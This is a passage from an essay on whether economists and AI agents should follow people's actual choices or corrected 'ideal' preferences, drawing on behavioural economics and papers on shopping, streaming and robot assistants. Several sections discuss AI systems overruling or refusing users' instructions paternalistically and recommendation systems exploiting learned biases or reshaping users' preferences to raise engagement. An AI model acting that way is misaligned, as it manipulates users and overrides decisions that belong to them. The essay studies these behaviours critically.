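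This patient has said nothing inconsistent, but Li and colleagues think that hardly matters, because a single answer can't reveal an inconsistency. They compare an analyst who is reassured by this to a doctor who declares a disease absent without testing for it. They say Bernheim and Rangel's procedure would leave the patient's vision as it is, because it finds no conflict in the data, and they expect most people to agree with that at first. Their argument is persuasive if the research has identified a real error in how people answer. But if loss aversion partly reflects what people care about, the patient's doctor would be risking the patient's sight to correct an attitude that wasn't a mistake.

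### Looking for the rational person inside

Infante and colleagues think that economists who purify preferences have not shown that inconsistent choices are mistakes. They argue that purification treats a person as an inner rational agent inside a psychological shell. On this view, the inner agent has consistent preferences, but inattention, poor calculation and weak self-control distort the person's choices. The economist tries to correct for these distortions and recover the inner agent's preferences.

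According to Infante and colleagues, psychologists have found no inner rational agent. Consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do, and purification assumes the inner agent's rationality without explaining it. A defender might identify the agent with slow, reflective thinking and the shell with fast, automatic thinking, which some psychologists call System 2 and System 1. But System 2 evolved later and seems mainly to help when System 1 gets into difficulty. There is no obvious reason to expect it could produce a complete set of consistent preferences by itself.

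The economist might give up the idea of an inner agent and ask instead what the person would choose with perfect powers of reasoning. To test this, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do. They ask whether he would choose the same food regardless of where it was placed.

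SuperReasoner would choose consistently if some correct formula converted pleasure and health into a single score, because he could calculate it. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that such a formula exists. Without one, SuperReasoner may find neither food better overall but still feel drawn to whichever is in front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he takes it. Perhaps a fully rational person must have a fixed ranking of every pair of options, in which case SuperReasoner would have to make one up. But the cafeteria director can't learn anything about Joe from an arbitrary ranking that an imaginary person invents to satisfy a theory.

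They make a similar point about the statistician Leonard Savage, who once gave inconsistent answers to a version of Allais's lottery problem. Savage preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. This embarrassed him, because it violated his own axioms. He then imagined 100 numbered tickets and noticed that, in each problem, 89 of them paid the same whichever option he took. Only the other 11 mattered, and in both problems they gave him the same choice between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He preferred the certain $500,000, so he reversed his second answer and said he had corrected an error.

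Savage's reasoning explains why he changed his mind, but he settled the conflict by trusting his reaction to a third question. Someone else might trust their reaction to the second problem and give up the certain $500,000 instead. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that Savage's answer is the only correct one, especially for people who don't accept his axioms. They also doubt that people who give Allais's pattern of answers have miscalculated. Prospect theory represents these people as if they had the probabilities wrong, but someone who has just read that a prize has a 1 per cent chance will give that figure if asked.

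These arguments are strong for choices about cake, mugs and lotteries. They are weaker for the smoker, and Infante and colleagues accept that a model with two competing systems may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. Even in the cafeteria case, the arguments show only that removing errors may leave some pairs of options unranked, since SuperReasoner would still reject cake he knew was poisoned, wherever it was displayed.

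Infante and colleagues would accept the arithmetic of Bleichrodt's correction if economists described it differently. They compare the correction to a model of unemployment in which every job seeker has one home. Real people may have two homes or none, so an economist has to classify them, but nobody believes that the classification reveals where they live. Similarly, a doctor could adjust a patient's answers to fit expected utility theory without claiming to have found the patient's hidden preferences. This claim is more modest, but it makes it harder for the doctor to justify the change from 0.90 to 0.65 to a patient who wakes up and asks about it.

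### Regret and coherence

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, from whom Infante and colleagues took the term "preference purification", agrees that people have no inner rational agent but denies that purification needs one. *The Econ within or the Econ above* (Beck, 2022) retells his example of a woman who cares about her health and knows that eating a lot of sugar is bad for it. She sometimes binges on it anyway and regrets it straight afterwards. Hausman thinks it uncontroversial that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were fully rational. An observer can work this out from her concern for her health, her knowledge about sugar and her regret, without a theory of how her mind produced them.

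This works well for the binges because all the other evidence about the woman supports the same conclusion. It is harder to apply to the mug sellers, because nothing in the experiment suggests that they regretted their prices. Infante and colleagues answered Hausman with counterexamples and argued that his case makes sense only if there is an inner rational agent after all.

Beck tries to resolve the deadlock by separating two meanings of "rational". A preference can be rational because the person reached it by good reasoning, or because it fits with the person's other attitudes. Infante and colleagues assume the first meaning in their criticism, so they look for a mental process that could do this reasoning. Beck defines purified preferences by fit alone, as the preferences of an imaginary version of the person whose attitudes are coherent and otherwise as close as possible to the person's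 actual attitudes. Purifying preferences therefore means making the person's attitudes coherent, rather than uncovering preferences hidden beneath them.

Beck's standard of coherence comes from the philosopher John Broome. One of its rules is that if you intend to achieve something, believe that a certain step is necessary, and believe that the step is up to you, you intend to take it. The woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and believes that the choice is hers. But she intends to eat the cake. Replacing that intention with one to eat the fruit makes her coherent with a single change.

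Dropping her intention to stay healthy would also make her coherent with one change, and would leave her free to eat the cake. Beck concedes that a person may often have several coherent versions that are equally close, and proposes to break ties with widely shared beliefs about what is good for people, such as the belief that health is good for them. Because these beliefs only break ties, they can't override a consistent and coherent preference for cake.

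Ties are likely in just the cases that started the argument. If Joe has no particular intention about his health, a version of him that always takes cake is about as close to him as one that always takes fruit. Beck's method would then probably choose fruit, because most people think health is good for you. That may be sensible advice, but it rests on most people's judgement rather than Joe's. Beck accepts that economists who defend purification this way may have to take a position on what makes people's lives go well, which some of them wanted to avoid.

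Another difficulty is that the coherent version isn't the person whose welfare is in question. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, warns that satisfying the preferences of someone's perfectly rational self might leave the actual person cold or even upset. Beck responds by treating preferences as evidence of what is good for people, instead of holding that satisfying them makes something good. The preferences of a coherent version of the woman might then be useful evidence even though that version doesn't exist. This depends on the principle that if the coherent version's preferences are a good guide to her own welfare, they are also a good guide to the welfare of the incoherent original. Beck finds this principle plausible but doesn't prove it. It seems safest when the change is small, since a version who has stopped wanting cake may be a poor judge of how much the actual woman would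 miss it.

Beck also admits that the idea of closeness needs more work. It doesn't settle whether a deep value should count for more than a passing wish, or even how many attitudes a person has. Someone who believes the solar system has fewer than nine planets presumably also believes it has fewer than eleven, and it is unclear whether that is one belief or two. Beck suggests instead counting the changes an observer would have to make, which helps in simple cases like the sugar binge.

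### Opportunities instead of rankings

Sugden, one of Infante's co-authors, would not rank the cake against the fruit. Under his opportunity criterion, people become better off when they gain options without losing any. He does not ask what they will choose, or whether they will choose consistently. Infante and colleagues add that economists could address their advice to citizens rather than to a benevolent planner, since citizens may know that their choices shift with the context and still want public officials to respect those choices.

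Fanciullo also suggests that economists look at opportunities, but for a different reason. People choose to visit the dentist even though nothing about it attracts them, and a perfectly rational person might accept some harm to spare someone else. So even error-free choices can be a poor measure of what benefits the chooser, and it may be safer to give people access to things like health, work and friends and let them use these themselves.

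Adding soup to a cafeteria's menu is an improvement by Sugden's criterion. The criterion doesn't settle where to put the cake, because both displays offer the same food. It also doesn't rank a menu with cake against one with soup instead, since neither menu contains everything on the other. And it can't help the doctor with the unconscious patient, who can't choose anything. A shopping agent could follow the criterion by offering more products, but couldn't use it to pick one when its owner wants it to.

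Some people also prefer fewer options, like the students who set themselves restrictive targets in the sleep experiment by Avery and colleagues. Sugden could reply that the chance to restrict oneself is a further opportunity, so a shop that lets smokers bar themselves from buying cigarettes adds to their opportunities. That seems right when people choose the restriction, but the chance to choose it doesn't help a smoker who never gets round to asking.

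Thoma argues that economists who want to defer to people's own views need not go as far as Sugden. She accepts most of his case against purification and develops it into a dilemma. If the corrected preferences are already in people's minds, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe about someone puzzled by Allais's lotteries. If the corrected preferences are only what people would want under better conditions, they may have little to do with what people want now. Thoma's example is a person who enjoys learning. She might not want to read if she already knew all publicly available information, but that is no reason to take away her books.

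Her solution starts from people's desires about particular features of the options, such as taste, health and price. People often have no overall ranking until they have to choose, and then put one together from these desires. An economist can defer to the desires and treat the ranking as the person's attempt to satisfy them. If the desires are vague about how much taste matters compared with health, more than one ranking may satisfy them equally well, and the position of the cake may settle which one the person uses that day.

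For example, suppose cake scores 8 for taste and 2 for health, fruit scores 4 and 7, and stale cake scores 5 and 2. Suppose also that the person gives weight t to taste and 1 − t to health, and that their desires determine only that t is between 0.4 and 0.7.

| Food | Value if t = 0.4 | Value if t = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Fruit | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Stale cake | 3.2 | 4.1 |

Fresh cake and fruit both rank above stale cake at every weight in the range, so the person will never choose stale cake when either is available. The person's desires don't settle whether fresh cake or fruit is better. An observer using Bernheim and Rangel's procedure would reach the same conclusions from the person's choices, provided the choices covered the whole range of weights. Thoma therefore thinks that their procedure withstands Sugden's criticism. It doesn't require an inner rational agent, and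 it doesn't have to treat choosing either the cake or the fruit as a mistake. Methods that produce a complete ranking, such as Bleichrodt's, don't withstand the criticism, because they may rank options precisely when the person's desires don't.

This gives the procedure a better foundation, but it doesn't make consistent choices reliable evidence of what a person desires. If cake stood at the front every day, Joe would always choose it, and an observer would wrongly conclude that he desired cake more. The procedure needs data from different settings, and a shop's records may cover only one.

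Thoma also raises a doubt about her own position, which defers to people about their ends but lets an economist correct them when they choose the wrong means. One possible reason for this deference is that people's freedom to decide matters, even when they are wrong about what is good for them. Thoma sees no clear reason why the same freedom shouldn't extend to choosing the wrong means.

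## Whether an agent may overrule what a person chooses

Thoma suspects that people's freedom to decide might matter even when they decide badly. If so, a choice is more than evidence of what would be good for the chooser. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes judgements that count as evidence from judgements that have authority. A judgement that counts as evidence gives others a reason to believe something, and they can discount it if the person who made it is unreliable. A judgement with authority gives others a reason to act because of who made it, whether or not they think it correct. For example, a doctor's opinion that a mole is harmless is evidence, while a patient's refusal to have it removed has authority.

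If a smoker's order for cigarettes is only evidence, a shopping agent can correct it for addiction, much as it would correct the reading from a thermometer that runs two degrees high. If the order has authority, the agent has a reason to buy the cigarettes even if it is certain that the smoker will regret them.

### From annotators to users

Coyne writes about the annotators whose comparisons developers use in RLHF. Sometimes these annotators only apply the designers' own views to more cases than the designers have time to judge. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, to their own preferences. They were inclined to reject applicants for the annotation work who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time.

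In Coyne's view, a lone annotator has no authority, because nobody elected them or agreed to obey them. A group of annotators can gain some authority, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if it is a random or representative sample of the public, and probably only if the developer agrees to be bound by it.

Coyne doesn't discuss people choosing for themselves, but the argument for authority seems stronger in their case. Annotators need to be representative because their judgements shape what strangers read, but a smoker who orders cigarettes is deciding about their own lungs and money, so they don't have to represent anybody. A company that sells an agent as the customer's assistant has also more or less agreed that the agent will take the customer's instructions.

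This authority covers only a user's decisions, and much of what an agent observes isn't a decision, such as a viewer failing to stop the next episode of a series when it starts by itself. A decision also covers only the case that the person decided. A smoker who says "Buy me a packet today" has decided only today's shopping. If the smoker has said nothing about next week's basket, two years of receipts are only evidence about what to put in it, and the agent can give them less weight because of addiction without overruling anyone. An agent could therefore use an elaborate model of bias and still follow every instruction. It overrules the smoker only when it replaces something the smoker has decided with its own inference.

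Some refusals have nothing to do with the user's own good. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a nurse robot that ignores a request for water because another patient is in distress, and a robot taxi that won't break the law even when nobody is looking. It also describes a robot that refuses an order because the person giving it is an alcoholic. Only this last refusal is paternalistic, since the others are based on the claims of other people or on the law.

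The paper also assumes that the user can override the robot's objection. This fits the view that the user has authority, because the robot can argue but must obey if overridden. It does less to protect the alcoholic's health, since someone who badly wants a drink will presumably override the robot every time.

A choice can also be evidence and have authority at once, which Coyne finds more plausible than the other combinations. The philosopher David Estlund compares political representatives to juries, whose verdicts people have reason to obey both because juries tend to be right and because their members are chosen at random. Similarly, users tend to know their own lives better than an agent does, and they have a right to run them. These two reasons for deferring to users usually agree, but they conflict when the agent has good grounds for thinking the user is wrong.

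### The case for deference

One argument for deference is that people would have little authority over their own choices if an agent deferred to them only when it was unsure. As its predictions improved, the agent would overrule them more often and leave them fewer decisions. In medicine, a patient can still refuse an operation when better scans make the surgeon more confident that it is needed.

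Agents also know less than they may appear to. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), an experimental study of paternalism, cites Friedrich Hayek's point that central planners can't pool the knowledge scattered among individuals the way market prices can. A shopping agent serves one person and may know a great deal about them, but it may not know that the smoker has a funeral tomorrow and has already arranged to quit on Monday.

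Designers might also pass off their own values as the user's. Coyne borrows the term "agency laundering" for a similar practice that shifts responsibility: a developer claims only to follow its annotators while keeping control of their judgements, so that they seem partly to blame for a harmful answer. Appeals to idealised preferences could hide a designer's influence in a similar way. A supermarket that wants to sell more of its own ready meals could say that its agent recommends what customers would choose on reflection, and no customer could prove otherwise.

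### What people do with the power to restrict others

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested how people use such power. In a laboratory in Cologne, 303 participants, called Choice Architects, decided which options another person could choose from. Each option combined a payment on the day with another six months later, and the Architects could remove up to two of the three options. They could also send advice or mark an option as a bad idea, so nobody had to remove an option just to express an opinion. Their own pay didn't depend on what they decided.

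The other participants, called Choosers, ranked all three options without knowing which were available, then received the available option they had ranked highest. Removing an option could therefore only change what they received, not spare them temptation. The table shows one of the menus.

| Option | Paid on the day | Paid six months later | Architects who removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | 4.3% |
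| Middle | €2 | €12 | 8.3% |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 | 38.9% |

Across the four main menus, Architects removed the least patient option about a third of the time, and 38 per cent of Architects never removed anything. In 65 per cent of the cases where an Architect removed something, they said the smaller set was better for the Chooser, and in 26 per cent they said it was worse.

Choosing €4 now at the cost of €13 in six months does look like a mistake, and present bias is the obvious explanation. To check whether the Architects were trying to correct it, Ambuehl and colleagues delayed every payment by a week in some rounds, so that no option offered immediate money. The Architects chose more patiently for themselves in these rounds and expected Choosers to do the same, yet they restricted the Choosers no less than in the other rounds. They apparently disapproved of impatience in general,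 even when present bias couldn't explain it.

Architects who were more patient in their own choices were stricter with others. Among Architects who ever restricted anyone, the most patient capped the immediate payment about €1 lower than the least patient did, where the largest possible difference was €5. If Architects had assumed that others shared their weaknesses, the most impatient should have been the strictest. Ambuehl and colleagues call the pattern they found ideals-projective paternalism, meaning that people restrict others as if their own ideals applied to everyone.

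Architects who never removed an option were just as ready to judge by their own standards as those who did. When the researchers made every Architect pick a single option for a Chooser, the patient Architects picked patient options whether or not they normally restricted people. Those who left Choosers free therefore evidently did so out of respect for the Chooser's choice.

Architects also expected others to choose as they would. The least patient Architects expected Choosers to take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient Architects expected. Patient Architects were therefore more likely to underestimate how many people their limits would affect. Among those who restricted anyone, 29.5 per cent of the most patient quarter underestimated this number, against 9 per cent of the least patient quarter. On average, though, Architects overestimated it, expecting their limits to bind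 9.5 per cent of people when the true figure was 5.6 per cent.

The Architects did take some account of what Choosers wanted. They were stricter with people who called themselves impatient and often regretted their decisions than with people who were impatient and happy about it. In a further test, each option paid out in two currencies at an exchange rate that only the Chooser knew, so the Architects had no grounds for disputing the Chooser's priorities. They restricted someone and called it helpful in 11.7 per cent of rounds, compared with 26 per cent in the main experiment.

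Ambuehl and colleagues call the patient Architects' restrictions misguided because they rested partly on false beliefs about what others would choose. The experiment doesn't establish that these Architects were wrong about what was good for people. The stakes were also small, and an AI company has far more data about its users than the Architects had about anyone. But data on behaviour can't show what should count as a mistake, so a designer who has to define that is in much the same position as an Architect. Engineers who don't smoke may easily believe that every smoker would quit on reflection. Beyond the menu choices, Ambuehl and colleagues found similarly that people who drank less were keener on raising alcohol taxes for people in another jurisdiction.

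### The case for correction

An agent that defers to a person's choice has usually influenced that choice. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that systems that structure people's interactions are never neutral, because any design makes some actions easier and others harder. They cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people like a medical treatment better when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the probabilities are the same. An agent that explains the treatment has to word it in some way, so the patient's answer will partly reflect the agent's wording, even if the agent then defers to it.

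If a shop automatically reorders a smoker's cigarettes every week, the smoker never has to decide to buy them, and the shop's records will show a loyal customer. If the shop then cites these purchases as the smoker's choice, it is taking credit for respecting a habit that it helped to maintain.

This is a good argument against treating a default as neutral, but it doesn't show that an agent may steer people however it likes. Some influence is unavoidable only because the agent must present the options somehow. It can describe the treatment both ways and see whether the patient's answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the wording didn't determine it, and the case for deference is as strong as before.

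Ignoring a known error can also do harm. An agent that sees its user about to pay the same bill twice should say so. But pointing out the error is enough, because the user can then decide with the right information. A warning would also be enough for someone who reaches for bleach, thinking it is water. Even stopping their hand wouldn't overrule them, because they never decided to drink bleach. The difficult cases are those where the user understands the warning and still wants to go ahead.

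People sometimes ask for more than a warning, like the students in Avery and colleagues' sleep study who set themselves restrictive targets. An agent that enforces such a request acts on the user's authority. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call preferences about one's own preferences meta-preferences, but add that a weak one shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. So an agent shouldn't treat every remark about wanting to smoke less as an order to stop buying cigarettes.

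Kanwal and Tran note that health services treat preferences for smoking and other drug use as products of addiction, misinformation and exposure, and so as proper targets for intervention. Medical ethics distinguishes a patient's autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. This distinction depends on how a preference arose, so a bad choice isn't enough to show that a patient's preference isn't autonomous. The distinction would support an agent that refuses to empty its user's bank account when the user asks during a psychotic episode. It gives less support to an agent that refuses to buy cigarettes for an addict who can discuss the risks calmly and has decided to keep smoking.

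### Instructions or intentions

Horter, Markham and colleagues ask, in the title of a paper listed in the *Schedule* for the March 2026 human-robot interaction conference HRI, whether robots should comply with our instructions or our intentions. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) gave a theoretical argument for intentions in *Should Robots be Obedient?* They showed that if a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers and acts on the person's preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally.

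Suppose a noisily rational person values tea 2 units more than coffee, with β = 1. They will order tea 88 per cent of the time and coffee, by mistake, the other 12 per cent, and an obedient robot will bring the wrong drink whenever they order coffee. A robot that has learned from past orders that the person prefers tea can bring tea every time, which gains an average of 2 × 0.12 = 0.24 units per order over the obedient robot.

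The robot would then bring tea to somebody who has just asked for coffee. The person may be grateful if the order was a slip, but if they wanted a change, the robot has overruled them because its model assumes that nobody ever wants one. The calculation also leaves out who has the authority to decide, because it scores the robot only by the drink the person ends up with. It treats the order as one more piece of imperfect evidence, so a robot that weighs all the evidence has an advantage over one that relies only on the latest order.

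When a drink order looks odd, a robot could get much of the benefit by asking "Coffee today?" This catches slips and leaves the decision with the person. It won't help with a bias that persists when the person is asked, because the smoker will say they do want the cigarettes.

### Knowing a bias well enough to exploit it

An agent needs a model of a person's bias to correct it, but it could also use that model to take advantage of the person. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, therefore argue that an AI system is safer if it learns people's preferences directly than if it learns their biases and infers their preferences from those. A system that has learned only your preferences can get something from you only by offering some of what you want, while one that has learned only your biases can do so only by exploiting them.

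They illustrate this with a simulated video service that tries to get a user to finish one video a day, chosen from 1,000. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that work on irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Let d be the squared distance between the video and the user's preferences, and k the squared distance between its tricks and the tricks that work on the user. Then

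probability of finishing the video = exp(−d − k)

value to the user of watching it = 10 − 100d

where zero is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. The tricks affect whether the user watches but add nothing to the value. Two invented videos show how the service's interests and the user's can conflict.

| Video | d | k | Chance the user finishes it | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
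| Suits the user's taste, few tricks that work | 0.05 | 0.70 | 47% | +5 |
| Poorer match, effective tricks | 0.15 | 0.10 | 78% | −5 |

In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation of 150 users, a service that wanted people to finish videos, and knew both their preferences and their irrationalities, got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos but left them worse off by about 2.4 on average. A service that always chose the video closest to the user's preferences got users to finish only 46 per cent, but left them better off by about 3.

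Two other services started with partial information, one only about users' preferences and the other only about their irrationalities. As the argument predicts, the service that started with preferences initially did users less harm than the fully informed service, and the one that started with irrationalities did more. But both kept learning from what users watched. The harm gradually grew as the first service learned which tricks worked, and shrank as the second learned what users liked. All the services that optimized for finished videos moved towards the same result, a loss of about 2.4.

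So in the simulation, learning preferences first only delays the harm. The reason is quite general. Behaviour depends on preferences and biases together, so a system that knows the preferences can often work out the biases by watching what the person does. Take the viewer with a present bias, for whom another episode brings pleasure worth 4 and tiredness worth 6. Suppose a streaming service knows these two values but has never heard of present bias. From the evening choices it learns that the episode feels better than sleep by 1. If b is the weight that the viewer puts on tomorrow, then

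4 − 6b = 1, so b = 0.5

The service can now use this number to design offers. Something that brings the viewer pleasure worth 2 tonight and harm worth 3 tomorrow will feel like a gain of 0.5, although it is a loss of 1 without the bias.

Learning what people want can also reveal how to manipulate them. Evans and colleagues' program infers values and biases jointly, so anyone who uses it to find out what Alice really wants for lunch also finds out that she can be tempted by a route past the doughnut shop. Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge that learning people's preferences tends to involve learning about their behaviour. Their recommendation is more convincing as advice about which to learn first, because while developers are still correcting a system's objective, they would rather it knew what people want than how to manipulate them.

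In the simulation, the service that left users better off differed from the bad ones in its objective. It chose videos by how well they matched the user's preferences, and knowing more about cliffhangers would not have changed its choice. Its success is partly built into the simulation, because the researchers defined the user's benefit as closeness to those same preferences. The size of the losses also depends on how much they assumed the user's time was worth, but the ranking of the services does not. The ranking suggests that keeping a system ignorant of biases is a weak safeguard if exploiting them serves its objective.

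### When the agent changes the preference

So far only the agent's knowledge has changed, but people's preferences also change, partly because of what they do. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people come to like an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak.

Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each evening of listening to either moves their liking for it a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. A music service guesses that they prefer jazz and plays it for ten evenings. Their liking for jazz rises to 0.83, so the guess now looks correct, as it would have if the service had guessed folk and played that instead. More data won't expose the problem, because the service's recommendations make the data fit its guess.

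An agent can change people's preferences whether it corrects their biases or takes their choices at face value. If it steers someone from cake to fruit, the person may like fruit a year later and be glad of the change, but they might have been equally glad after a year of cake. Approval that the agent has produced is therefore weak evidence that the agent was right, a difficulty Sunstein raised about people's judgements after a nudge. An agent may also have an incentive to change preferences. Gorman and Armstrong cite work finding that systems that learn their objective while pursuing it can benefit from manipulating what they learn. A service scored on user satisfaction could raise its score by giving users tastes that are easier to serve, as well as by serving their existing tastes better.

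Franklin and colleagues distinguish acceptable preference change from manipulation by how the change comes about. They don't forbid an agent from ever changing people's preferences, which would rule out teaching. They suggest that people also have preferences about how their preferences change, which they call preference-change preferences. They draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to covert influence because it leaves people unable to understand why they want what they want. Learning about a subject or deliberately working on one's character passes this test, while subliminal messages and induced addiction fail it.

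By that standard, the shopping agent can show the smoker accurate figures on lung disease and explain why it is doing so. It can't quietly move cigarettes down the search results each week until the smoker stops looking for them, even if the smoker ends up healthier and content. The test is less helpful with the jazz listener, who knows what has been playing but may not realise that it has changed their taste. Telling the listener would help, though many people told that a service has shaped their taste won't mind and will keep it.

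Franklin and colleagues also use this point to criticise idealised preferences. The usual conditions of full information, calm and plenty of time to think are themselves preferences about how to form preferences. Some people feel most truly themselves when they are in love or angry, and might not accept that a calm version of themselves speaks for them. An agent that moves such a person towards their calm, informed preferences is changing them according to somebody else's idea of improvement, and would need to ask whether they share that idea.

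### Making an option fail on purpose

An agent may also have reason to interfere in order to learn. Biechy and colleagues' test for confirmation bias makes a favoured option fail until an unbiased user would give up on it. If the test were applied to real people, an agent that orders someone's meals might arrange a run of bad ones from their favourite restaurant.

The obvious objection is that the agent would be deceiving its user, and the harm would continue after the test ended. A user with no bias takes the bad meals as information about the restaurant and stops going there. The agent learns that nothing was wrong with this user's judgement, but it has given them a false belief, changed what they want and lost the restaurant a customer. A user with the bias may hardly notice the bad meals, so the test most harms the people who least need correction.

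Asking users to consent to staged failures in advance would make the test acceptable but less informative. Users could agree to them as patients in a drug trial agree that they may receive a placebo, as long as the failures were occasional, the stakes were low and the agent disclosed them afterwards. But a user who knows that some failures are staged has a good reason to ignore a bad meal and go back to the restaurant, which is exactly how a user with confirmation bias behaves.

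An agent could instead wait for failures that happen anyway, such as the chef's night off, and see whether the user notices. This takes longer, and Biechy and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover it, but the agent doesn't have to cause any failures itself.

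## Acting when it is unclear which preference counts

An agent often has to act before anyone can tell whether a person is biased. When the viewer's episode ends at eleven at night, the agent must either play another one or stop. Designers have proposed several ways to decide in such cases without committing the agent to follow either revealed or idealised preferences in general.

### Weighing two readings of the viewer

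An agent can keep more than one observation model, give each a probability, and choose the action with the best average result. Two models fit the viewer's choices equally well. If the viewer underestimates in the morning how much they will enjoy television, another episode is better than sleep by 1. If they have a present bias, it is worse by 2. Let q be the probability the agent gives to the first model, and count stopping as 0. Then

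value of playing = q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−2) = 3q − 2

so without further information the agent should play the episode only if q is above two-thirds.

The agent could also ask. Suppose for now that the viewer's answer is always right and that the interruption costs 0.2. The agent will then play the episode only when it really is better, so

value of asking = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 − 0.2 = q − 0.2

| q | Play | Stop | Ask | Best action |
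|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.7 | 0 | −0.1 | Stop |
| 0.3 | −1.1 | 0 | +0.1 | Ask |
| 0.8 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.6 | Ask |
| 0.95 | +0.85 | 0 | +0.75 | Play |

Asking is best whenever q is between 0.2 and 0.9.

*Value of Information* (2026) sets out the general rule. For each possible question, the agent estimates how much better it would do after hearing the answer than by acting now, and subtracts the burden of asking. It asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive net value.

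Whether the agent should ask depends on how much a wrong guess would matter, as well as on how unsure it is. At q = 0.2 and q = 0.8 the agent is equally unsure which model is right, but asking gains nothing at 0.2 and gains 0.2 at 0.8. At 0.8 the agent would otherwise play the episode, and a wrong guess would leave the viewer worse off by 2. At 0.2 it would otherwise stop, and a wrong guess would only deprive the viewer of a pleasure worth 1. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) makes the same point about clarifying questions in general, that uncertainty matters most when mistakes have serious consequences. The 0.2 subtracted for the bother of being asked is a guess about the viewer's patience. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes training assistants to stay within the amount of effort that users choose to put in.

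An agent that is certain (q = 0 or q = 1) never asks, because asking can only lose it 0.2. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove a related result about an agent that can either act or defer to a person. The agent always defers to a fully rational person, but it defers to a person who makes mistakes only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what they want. This is a reason to keep the less likely model.

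Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues built an assistant that works this way (*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, 2026). A language model lists possible interpretations of a request, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and simulates the user's replies to possible questions. In a simulated kitchen, the assistant cooked for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of these preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained for the task satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, the assistant asked fewer questions when users could easily correct a wrong answer.

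But the simulated users had fixed preferences, so they always had a right answer to give. That is realistic for preferences about milk. Correcting the agent afterwards would also do little for a viewer with a present bias, who is unlikely to object late at night when the agent starts another episode.

### Where the numbers come from

The agent can't learn q from the viewer's bedtime choices, since both models fit them equally well. Other evidence could help, such as the laboratory measure of present bias that Avery and colleagues used with their students. But part of the disagreement may not be factual. If the question is whether caring more about tonight than tomorrow is a mistake, q is the weight a designer gives to an ethical view, and the agent can't learn it from data.

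The calculation also assumes that the two models share a scale, so that a loss of 2 in one matters twice as much as a gain of 1 in the other. Both models set the precision β to 1, but this is a convention about units. Suppose a unit in the present-bias model matters only half as much to the viewer as a unit in the other. The loss of 2 then counts as 1, playing the episode is worth 2q − 1, and the agent should play it without asking if q is above 0.8, rather than 0.9. So at q = 0.85 the best action depends on how the two units compare, which nobody has measured.

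### When the answer depends on the hour

Asking looks much less attractive if the answer may be wrong. Suppose the viewer gives the right answer with probability r, whichever model is true, and the agent does what they say. At q = 0.3, asking is then worth

0.3r − 2 × 0.7(1 − r) − 0.2 = 1.7r − 1.6

which is above zero only if the viewer is right more than 94 per cent of the time.

The viewer's reply may be far less informative. In the evening they usually ask for the episode, and in the morning they usually say they should sleep that night. Both models predict these replies, so neither reply changes q. If the agent wants only evidence about what is good for the viewer, it should not ask, which avoids the loss of 0.2. It could ask which of the two replies to follow, but the viewer would also have to answer that in the morning or the evening.

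The reply may also matter because people arguably have authority over decisions about their own lives, even when they decide badly. On that view, the agent should play the episode when the viewer asks for it, whatever q is. But if the viewer told the agent that morning to stop at eleven, the viewer has made two conflicting decisions about the same evening. The agent has to treat one as final, and it can't use the calculation to choose between them, because q concerns only what is good for the viewer. By convention, a later instruction usually replaces an earlier one. This works well when someone changes a restaurant order, but it also lets people cancel a plan when they face the temptation it was meant to guard against.

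### Rules for one's later self

The viewer can say in advance which instruction should take priority. In the morning, they might tell the agent to stop after one episode on weeknights and to ignore any request for more. The morning instruction then takes priority because the viewer decided it should, and the designer doesn't have to decide which self is the real one.

Such rules have a weakness, because people make them without knowing what the evening will be like. If the viewer's mistake is to underestimate their enjoyment, they are worse off by 1 every time the rule stops an episode. The rule will also apply on the night a friend comes round to watch the finale. Exceptions would help, but someone who wants another episode can usually find a reason to claim one. A compromise is to let the viewer cancel the rule whenever they like, with the change taking effect the next morning. This limits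 the harm from a bad rule to one night and still protects the viewer from a passing impulse.

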